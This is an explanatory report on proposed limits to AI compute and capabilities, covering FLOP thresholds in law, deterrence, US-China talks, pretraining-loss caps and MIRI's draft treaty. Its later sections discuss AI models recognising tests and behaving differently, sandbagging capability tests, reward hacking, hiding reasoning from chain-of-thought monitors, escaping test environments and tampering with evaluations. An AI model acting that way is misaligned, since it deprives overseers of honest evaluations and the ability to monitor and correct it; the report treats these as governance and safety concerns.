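# How large limits on AI compute and capabilities should be, and whether they can deter or reassure

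## What is being limited, and for what purpose

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) are rules that restrict the computing power a developer may own or use, the abilities its models may have, or how fast those abilities may grow. Governments, AI companies and researchers have proposed them. Supporters mostly worry that AI systems will become more capable than people can control, and that competition, above all between the United States and China, will push developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. As of December 2026, no binding international cap exists, but several laws attach duties to very large models, and the US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI incidents.

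A limit on AI compute or capabilities that is too generous leaves in place the danger it was meant to prevent. Under a tight limit, a small amount of cheating gives a larger advantage, inspectors have to find smaller violations, and each party has less compute or capability to counter anyone who never agreed to the limit.

### Compute and its units

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the output. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips can do both, and the computing power that either uses is usually called "compute".

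The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. A training run's size is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the number format usual in training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 10^11 chip-seconds. Ten thousand H100s working at full speed would finish it in about 116 days. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of full speed. At that rate, the same 10,000 chips would need almost a year, and 100,000 chips would need about five weeks.

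Developers own many different chips, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later B200 is roughly two and a half times as fast as the H100, so 10,000 B200s count as about 25,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough. For example, the H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed, but its larger and faster memory lets it run big models noticeably faster.

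A limit has to treat training and inference differently. A training run is a single large project with an end, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model and can be spread over many sites. Each use also takes little compute. As a rule of thumb, producing one word-piece takes about two FLOP per active parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The compute of a 10^25 FLOP training run would be enough for such a model to produce some 50 trillion word-pieces. A developer that has finished training a model therefore already owns the hardware to run it at great scale, and a rule that covers only training does not limit that use.

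Compute became the usual object of control partly because the alternatives are hard to inspect. Outsiders cannot reliably determine how a model works internally, and often its developer cannot either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five arguments for starting from the hardware. Compute is necessary, and the amount used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. It is detectable, since large chip clusters occupy buildings and draw a lot of power. It is excludable, meaning that a government can withhold a chip from someone, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. It is also quantifiable, and it is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

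Each of these arguments has a weakness. The Board itself notes that excludability makes compute a contested resource, because some countries already use export controls to keep key hardware from others. It also notes that a developer can avoid checks on location by renting compute in another jurisdiction. A more basic difficulty is that people fear what AI systems can do, and compute is only a proxy for that.

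### Five kinds of limit

The broadest kind of limit covers all the chips a state or company holds, whatever their use. The closest thing in force is the set of US restrictions on which chips Chinese buyers may acquire. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. These rules bind only one side, and they slow the growth of a rival's stock without capping the total.

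A limit on a single training run restricts how much compute a developer may use to train one model, but not the total stock of compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed such a limit in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Their treaty would ban the development of any model trained with more than an agreed amount of compute.

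Other proposals would limit the capabilities a model turns out to have. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each leading laboratory, with checkpoints that activate when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities, as the China technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A milder version restricts access to the model but not its development. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, suggests in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that once a model's cyberattack skills pass a threshold, its provider might have to verify users' identities and monitor them. Providers cannot do this for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it.

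A speed limit restricts how fast capabilities may grow but does not cap the level they may finally reach. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, includes measures to manage the pace of development among its principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

Finally, a limit can apply to the share of compute that goes to a particular use. A government might let a company build any number of data centres but cap the fraction of chips that train new models, leaving the rest to serve customers. No state has such a rule. OpenAI made a related voluntary promise in July 2023, which set a minimum for safety work. It said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Such a promise gives little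 assurance when outsiders cannot check it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the research team never received the compute.

### Thresholds now in law

A threshold is a level that triggers a duty, such as reporting or testing, and a developer that performs the duty may exceed the threshold, while a cap is a level that nobody may exceed. The FLOP numbers in current law are all thresholds.

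| Law | Level | Main duties above the level | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP in training | Notify the European Commission; test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In application since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days; the largest companies also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
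| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with incidents due within 72 hours | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department | Issued October 2023; revoked January 2025 |

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer may argue that it does not. The Commission may also designate a smaller model, or change the threshold as technology advances. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and face much lighter duties. The revoked US order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which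 its drafters regarded as more dangerous for their size. It separately required owners to report any tightly networked cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s.

China's binding rules have a different trigger. According to Zhao, they apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, however much compute went into the model. Some duties, including security assessments and filings, can apply before launch, and regulators may examine the training data and algorithms. It may be unclear whether releasing open weights alone counts as providing a service. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is guidance that courts cannot enforce. American and Chinese negotiators would thus start from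 legal systems that apply at different stages of a model's development and use.

A threshold can become a cap if authorities can refuse to accept that a developer has met the duty attached to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out compute would check the notification before granting access. This could grow into a licensing system. If an authority could then refuse a licence, the threshold for needing one would be a cap for the developers it turned down.

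### Deterrence, assurance and credibility

Deterrence means discouraging an act by persuading someone that it is not worth doing. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two ways of doing this. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty afterwards, such as sanctions or retaliation. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a good lock does for burglary. With AI limits, punishment might mean trade sanctions on a country that exceeds the agreed level, and denial might mean withholding chips from it or inspecting so closely that it could not get far before others reacted.

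A government might want to deter two kinds of act, and arguments about AI limits often fail to distinguish them. One is a breach of the limit. The other is an attack or act of coercion unrelated to the limit, such as a cyberattack, which a strong AI capability may help to prevent or answer. A smaller permitted stock can make one easier to deter and the other harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, was arguing about the second when he said, in the Straits Times report, that keeping the American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Bessent is right, a cap that removed the lead would weaken that defence even if everyone complied.

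Assurance means convincing another party that one is keeping a limit, or will not exploit that party's restraint. Deterrence depends on it. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to punish an action works only if the other side believes it will be left alone if it refrains. Credibility is the degree to which others believe that a party has the means and the will to carry out a threat or promise. If a state gives up most of its chips, others may find its threats less believable and its promises not to race ahead more believable, because it has less computing power with which to do either.

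How a limit deters or reassures depends on whom it is meant to influence. A rival state that signs the same limit wants evidence that the other signatory is complying, and it must expect its own cheating to be found if it is to be deterred. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists three purposes for verification: detecting non-compliance, deterring deliberate violation and building confidence. Providing evidence of compliance carries a risk, because information about the location and number of chips can expose other secrets.

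A state or group outside the agreement has no obligations under it and gives no inspectors access. Against such an outsider, the signatories must rely on the compute and capabilities they have kept. Suppose two signatories may each hold a million H100-equivalents and an outsider holds 50,000, which gives each signatory a twenty-to-one advantage. If the cap falls to 100,000, that advantage falls to two to one, even if the outsider adds no compute. Small groups are even harder to deter by punishment, because a victim may not know whom to punish, so deterring them has to rely mostly on denial.

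The third audience is the public, who can neither inspect a data centre nor retaliate, and so have to rely on auditors, regulators and courts. Six US companies that signed an AI accord with the White House have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these commitments restricts how capable the models may become. A regulator's finding might satisfy citizens at home but do little to reassure a foreign intelligence service.

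### Where diplomacy stands

US and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, during a round of trade talks, the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days. Afterwards both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a further AI dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent later said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

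None of this restricts anyone's chips or models. On the day the state visit's talks opened, President Donald Trump wrote that AI should be left "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi spoke that day of keeping AI under human control, a phrase that does not specify how capable AI may be. Reddy sees the outcome as a collective action problem in which companies cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries cannot because of other countries. On that reading, incident hotlines and shared testing methods are the feasible agreements because neither side has to give up any strength to get them.

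The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in its account of the meeting but no restriction on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report notes a narrower precedent from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained what would count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance. In the terms set out above, the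 understanding is a promise about conduct with very little assurance and no limit on capability.

In a speech in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but also said that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cited a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations. No text has followed that settles which of these positions is US policy.

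Other governments are pressing for more. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an AI compact for the G20 group of large economies, to be agreed when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK lists four parts, none of which is a cap: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. The G20 will meet before then in Miami, on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Trump expects Xi to attend. In September a White House official said that the United States would use its G20 presidency to press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

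## Choosing what to count: chips, training runs or model quality

Suppose two governments agree that AI models should become no more capable than the best ones now on sale. Their treaty could cap the chips each side owns, the FLOP used in a training run, how well a model predicts text, or its score on a set of tests. None of these converts into another at a fixed rate, so two caps that look equally strict at signing may soon allow quite different models. The choice of unit also affects who gives up most. A country with few chips and excellent researchers would lose little under a cap on chips, but a cap on test scores would restrict it as much as its rival. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they counted missile launchers, which satellites could see, instead of warheads.

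Four questions help compare the units. Can a developer know the quantity before training begins? If not, the limit can only apply to a model that already exists. Does the quantity rise with the danger the limit is meant to prevent? Can outsiders check it? Can a developer easily change the measured value while continuing the same work? The table has short answers for five units, including pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training.

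| Unit | Known before training? | Tracks danger? | Can outsiders check it? | Can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Yes | Loosely | Yes, for large sites | With difficulty, at scale |
| Chip-hours by use | Yes, as a budget | Better than total chips | Only from company logs | Yes, by relabelling work |
| Training FLOP | Yes | Loosely | Roughly; exactly only from logs | Yes, by moving compute out of the final run |
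| Pretraining loss | Roughly | Only for gains made in pretraining | Only with access to the model | Yes, at little cost |
| Capability tests | No | Most directly | Only with access to the model | Yes, by testing badly |

### Chips and chip-hours

Chips are the easiest thing to count from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses satellite images and building permits to follow the computing power of large data centres, and estimates how many chips manufacturers ship. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents. This unit measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. The number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% in that quarter, but their combined computing power doubled. A cap on the number of chips would have missed much of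 that growth, so H100-equivalents are the better count.

The weakness of counting chips is that the total is the same whether they serve customers or build a more capable successor. Progress also depends on better methods, which may need very little hardware to discover. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ones. A cap on chips would therefore slow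 research without ending it.

Counting chip-hours by purpose is meant to separate harmless from worrying use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record every job its chips perform, with the hours used, the kind of work, the model and the data. The company would weight the hours by how powerful each chip is, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares. In their illustration, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of a company's compute. Under pacing, serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic method could verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure would look for loopholes. They argue that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%, but this is untested because no company has yet gone through such an audit under a binding limit.

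The accounting also depends on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly agree on, and under which cutting the restricted work would slow progress even if companies renamed their projects. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, they note, but it would leave companies no spare compute for safety research and would cut off outside users. They choose a narrower definition that errs toward including harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which seems to conflict with the evidence Scher cites, in which a handful of chips was enough for half the innovations.

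### Training compute

Developers train a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and rewards for good results make it more likely to use the methods that produced them.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that regulators in several countries had based their rules largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. The size of a run was a convenient measure because a developer that has booked its chips can calculate it in advance, and an inspector who knows the chips and the schedule can repeat the calculation. But Caputo was already warning in January 2025 that gains from pretraining might be levelling off, and that companies were turning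 to models that do more of their reasoning while answering.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Some of these models pushed the frontier, and many used far less compute, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). This makes training FLOP harder to rely on. If Anthropic counts operations as California and New York do, most of its models from this year fall below the threshold in those states' laws, though any above 10^25 FLOP would still meet the EU's. A fixed FLOP threshold also becomes less strict as methods improve.

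The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can check training FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that outside estimates had assumed far more compute than the disclosure showed. An analyst who knows the size of a data centre can calculate the most compute it could have supplied in a given time, which is useful for a limit on total stock. But the analyst needs the developer's records to learn how much of that compute went into one model.

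Even with the records, somebody has to decide what counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, but probably more for the whole project, including experiments. It put OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet GPT-5 was the better model, by about as much as the frontier normally advances in a year on Epoch AI's measure. A cap on the final run alone would have favoured the stronger model. It would also encourage developers to shift compute into experiments or into generating better training data, where it would not count. California's law partly closes this gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not earlier experiments.

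Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, 凤凰网 reports. This is consistent with the small final training runs, because laboratories use much of their compute to find the methods that keep those runs small.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits on pretraining loss

If better methods make FLOP a poor guide, one answer is to measure what pretraining achieves instead of how much compute it uses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in a November 2026 essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and published the company's measurements to start the process.

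A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers give it a text that it did not see in training and note the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, so "log-perplexity", the figure Pachocki reports, is the same as loss. A perfect predictor would score 0. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.99, or about 37%. Pachocki's test text is code from OpenAI's codebase, and he links successive loss values to new abilities.

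| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (still ahead) | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

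He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A later limit would follow the first. He named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted.

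The argument for capping loss rather than FLOP is that a loss cap accounts for better training methods. If a developer learns to reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a FLOP cap becomes ten times looser for that developer, while a loss cap does not change. A developer can also forecast a large run's loss from smaller runs, measure it during training, and stop at the cap. Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, whereas loss has remained in use since GPT-2.

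Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand that particular abilities would appear at particular loss values, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the fall in loss explains the jump in mathematics, since many things about the models were improving at once. Anyone who sets a loss limit today is therefore guessing which values are safe.

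There may be little time left to guess. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window would take roughly three years at the older pace and five or six months at the newer one. The fit rests on only a few recent models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration could be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely.

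Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in his measure:

- Laboratories use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Loss does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- Loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. A model that reasons step by step is far more capable, but its loss does not fall.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go, because part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller gains in loss will represent larger gains in ability.

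The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the proposal and reported, with OpenAI's permission, that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because they also split text into tokens in the same way, but other laboratories split it differently. If one laboratory's tokens averaged four bytes and another's averaged three, models that predict the same text equally well could have losses per token of 0.80 and 0.60. Suleyman suggests reporting the loss per byte, which is about 0.29 bits for both. A common test would still need a text that no developer has trained on, and somebody they all trust to hold it.

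Not knowing the lowest possible loss makes it harder to choose a limit. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 covers half of the remaining distance. If it is 0.30, the same fall covers about a sixth. Equal changes in the limit could therefore allow very different changes in capability, and nobody can say how different until models reach those losses.

### Kaplan's reply

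Kaplan answered on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it does not capture reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology news report, includes the figures, which show OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark results into one number.

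| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI had used extensive reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason, which raised their scores without changing how well the underlying models predicted text. The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Low loss indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, but a limit needs evidence that the models it allows are weak, and high loss does not provide it.

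The scores come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but Epoch AI's public index gives similar ones, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are about a year and a half of progress that a loss limit would not have detected. Similarly, GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it came out, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

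Loss can still be useful. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's curve changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply to GPT-6.2. Loss would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 and a much better one in 2026. Nobody knows in advance which stage of training will bring the next gains, which is a problem for a treaty.

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily alter its training to raise its loss without making the model worse. Pachocki notes in his essay that loss on code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. A developer under a limit tested on code might raise its loss in a similar way, by leaving some code out of pretraining and teaching programming afterwards. Laboratories have always tried to get their loss as low as they can, so its good record as a measure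 comes from a time when no one had a reason to inflate it.

Kaplan also worries that a loss limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A company that could not improve its pretrained model would do more of this training, perhaps on a smaller model, and he thinks that carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. A model that learns from rewards may find ways to earn them without doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网. The company's automated tests also found slightly less misbehaviour in its larger models. Scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because it covers only four models from one company and the differences are small. Kaplan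 also cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested, which makes such results harder to interpret.

Kaplan's reply gives Pachocki's argument some support. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought when told to. Less of a model's reasoning would then be visible to monitors that read the chain of thought. Pachocki wants to hold pretraining back until something replaces those monitors. Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen the monitoring models in step with the models they watch. The two disagree partly about measurement and partly about whether it is more dangerous to get the next capability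 gain from pretraining or from reinforcement learning.

In place of a single loss limit, Kaplan proposes to track several things together:

- loss, which laboratories would continue to share;
- the capabilities of the finished model, on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the model's ability to evade monitoring, which evaluators would test directly;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

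Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the figures for models that the public cannot use. Kaplan also suggests pairing these measures with Dario Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new model to develop its successors. A developer would find it harder to game all of these measures at once than to game loss alone, but Kaplan's list gives no numbers at which anyone would have to stop.

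### Testing the finished model

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, but they give results only after training, when someone could already steal the model or use it. Before then, developers can only forecast the score.

An index is also an unstable basis for a treaty limit. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index on 4 November 2026. o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal version and 147.06 on the public one, so a cap of 148 would forbid the model only on Anthropic's version. The parties would have to freeze one version, including its test questions, and accept that it would become less informative as models mastered the questions. Equal gains in points also don't necessarily mean equal increases in danger.

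The deeper problem with capping model quality is that it requires proof of what a model cannot do. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failure may come from a real lack of ability, a badly worded prompt, missing tools or too little time. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* accounts for this by making separate forecasts for agents with and without carefully optimised tools and prompts. A rule that sets a maximum score would have to specify how hard testers must try, and a developer close to the maximum would prefer less thorough testing.

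Evaluators can also run out of tasks. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. This works when the test set includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved some of the hardest ones. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Under a 24-hour cap, neither the developer nor its critics could have shown whether the model complied. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive to make and later models will solve those too. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

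Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that tests of whether models behave as intended cannot cover every situation, and adds that newer models often recognise as artificial an environment that earlier models took for real. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how testers would judge them respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a fixed correction, because models that suspect a test may behave worse as well as better. A model that recognises a capability test could also deliberately perform below its ability.

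Outsiders need access to the model to check any of this. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

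Because each unit can be measured at a different time, a limit could use several in sequence. An authority could use planned FLOP to decide which projects to watch, loss to decide when to pause a run, and capability tests to decide what the developer may do with the result. A small, efficient run might still fall below the FLOP threshold, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have if it were set at 10^26. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what happens to a model over the limit. The developer could delete it, retrain it to be weaker or keep it under guard, but its staff would still know how they had made it.

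## Setting the number from the danger to be prevented

Governments that agree to count training FLOP still have to choose a limit. One way is to estimate how much compute a dangerous AI system would need and set the limit safely below that. The fullest public attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper defines ASI as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

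| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No declaration or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer declares the run in advance; inspectors approve and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

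Existing models would stay in use. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the parameters of many of them, so no government could withdraw those. The lower limit on further training would stop people from improving existing models by much. Because chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, the draft would have inspectors count either the operations performed or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever was higher.

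MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is tight. A run of that size cost about a million dollars in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used three times as much compute for DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI used about five times as much for gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download. The EU's threshold is ten times as high as MIRI's cap, and California's is a hundred times as high.

### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains MIRI's choice of thresholds. MIRI's researchers want the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe. But nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or even a model that could do AI research by itself.

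Scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, predict only a model's pretraining loss, which does not convert reliably into abilities. They also hold only while training methods and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore calls its 10^24 FLOP cap a gamble that nobody could build ASI with that much compute using the methods available when the treaty starts. Inspectors do not check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so that threshold adds a second gamble that any better methods people secretly develop after the treaty begins will be too weak to build ASI with that much compute.

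Nobody can calculate where the danger starts, so a limit can only be set by reference to existing models. MIRI's researchers believed in 2025 that the best models were not yet dangerous in the way that concerned them. They still proposed a cap far below those models, because the models might be close to dangerous. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI also expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, and expected that by then better methods would produce more capable models from the same number of FLOP.

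The next step is to judge which mistake is worse. A cap that is too low deprives people of useful AI, while one that is too high may let someone train a system that nobody can contain. MIRI compares the choice to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. Critics of a low cap dispute the comparison's assumptions that braking does little harm and that the other cars stop too.

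MIRI also wanted to avoid catching hobbyists by accident. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000, so nobody will cross the threshold with a few old gaming computers. Renting is much cheaper. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, 10^22 costs about $10,000, which a university laboratory or a small company can afford. They would not cross the threshold by accident, but they would need permission from two governments for a fairly ordinary project.

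MIRI chose a lower limit because of the danger, and gave little weight to how easily inspectors could check it. A 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000, so verification alone would favour a higher cap. MIRI accepted that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as its rules require.

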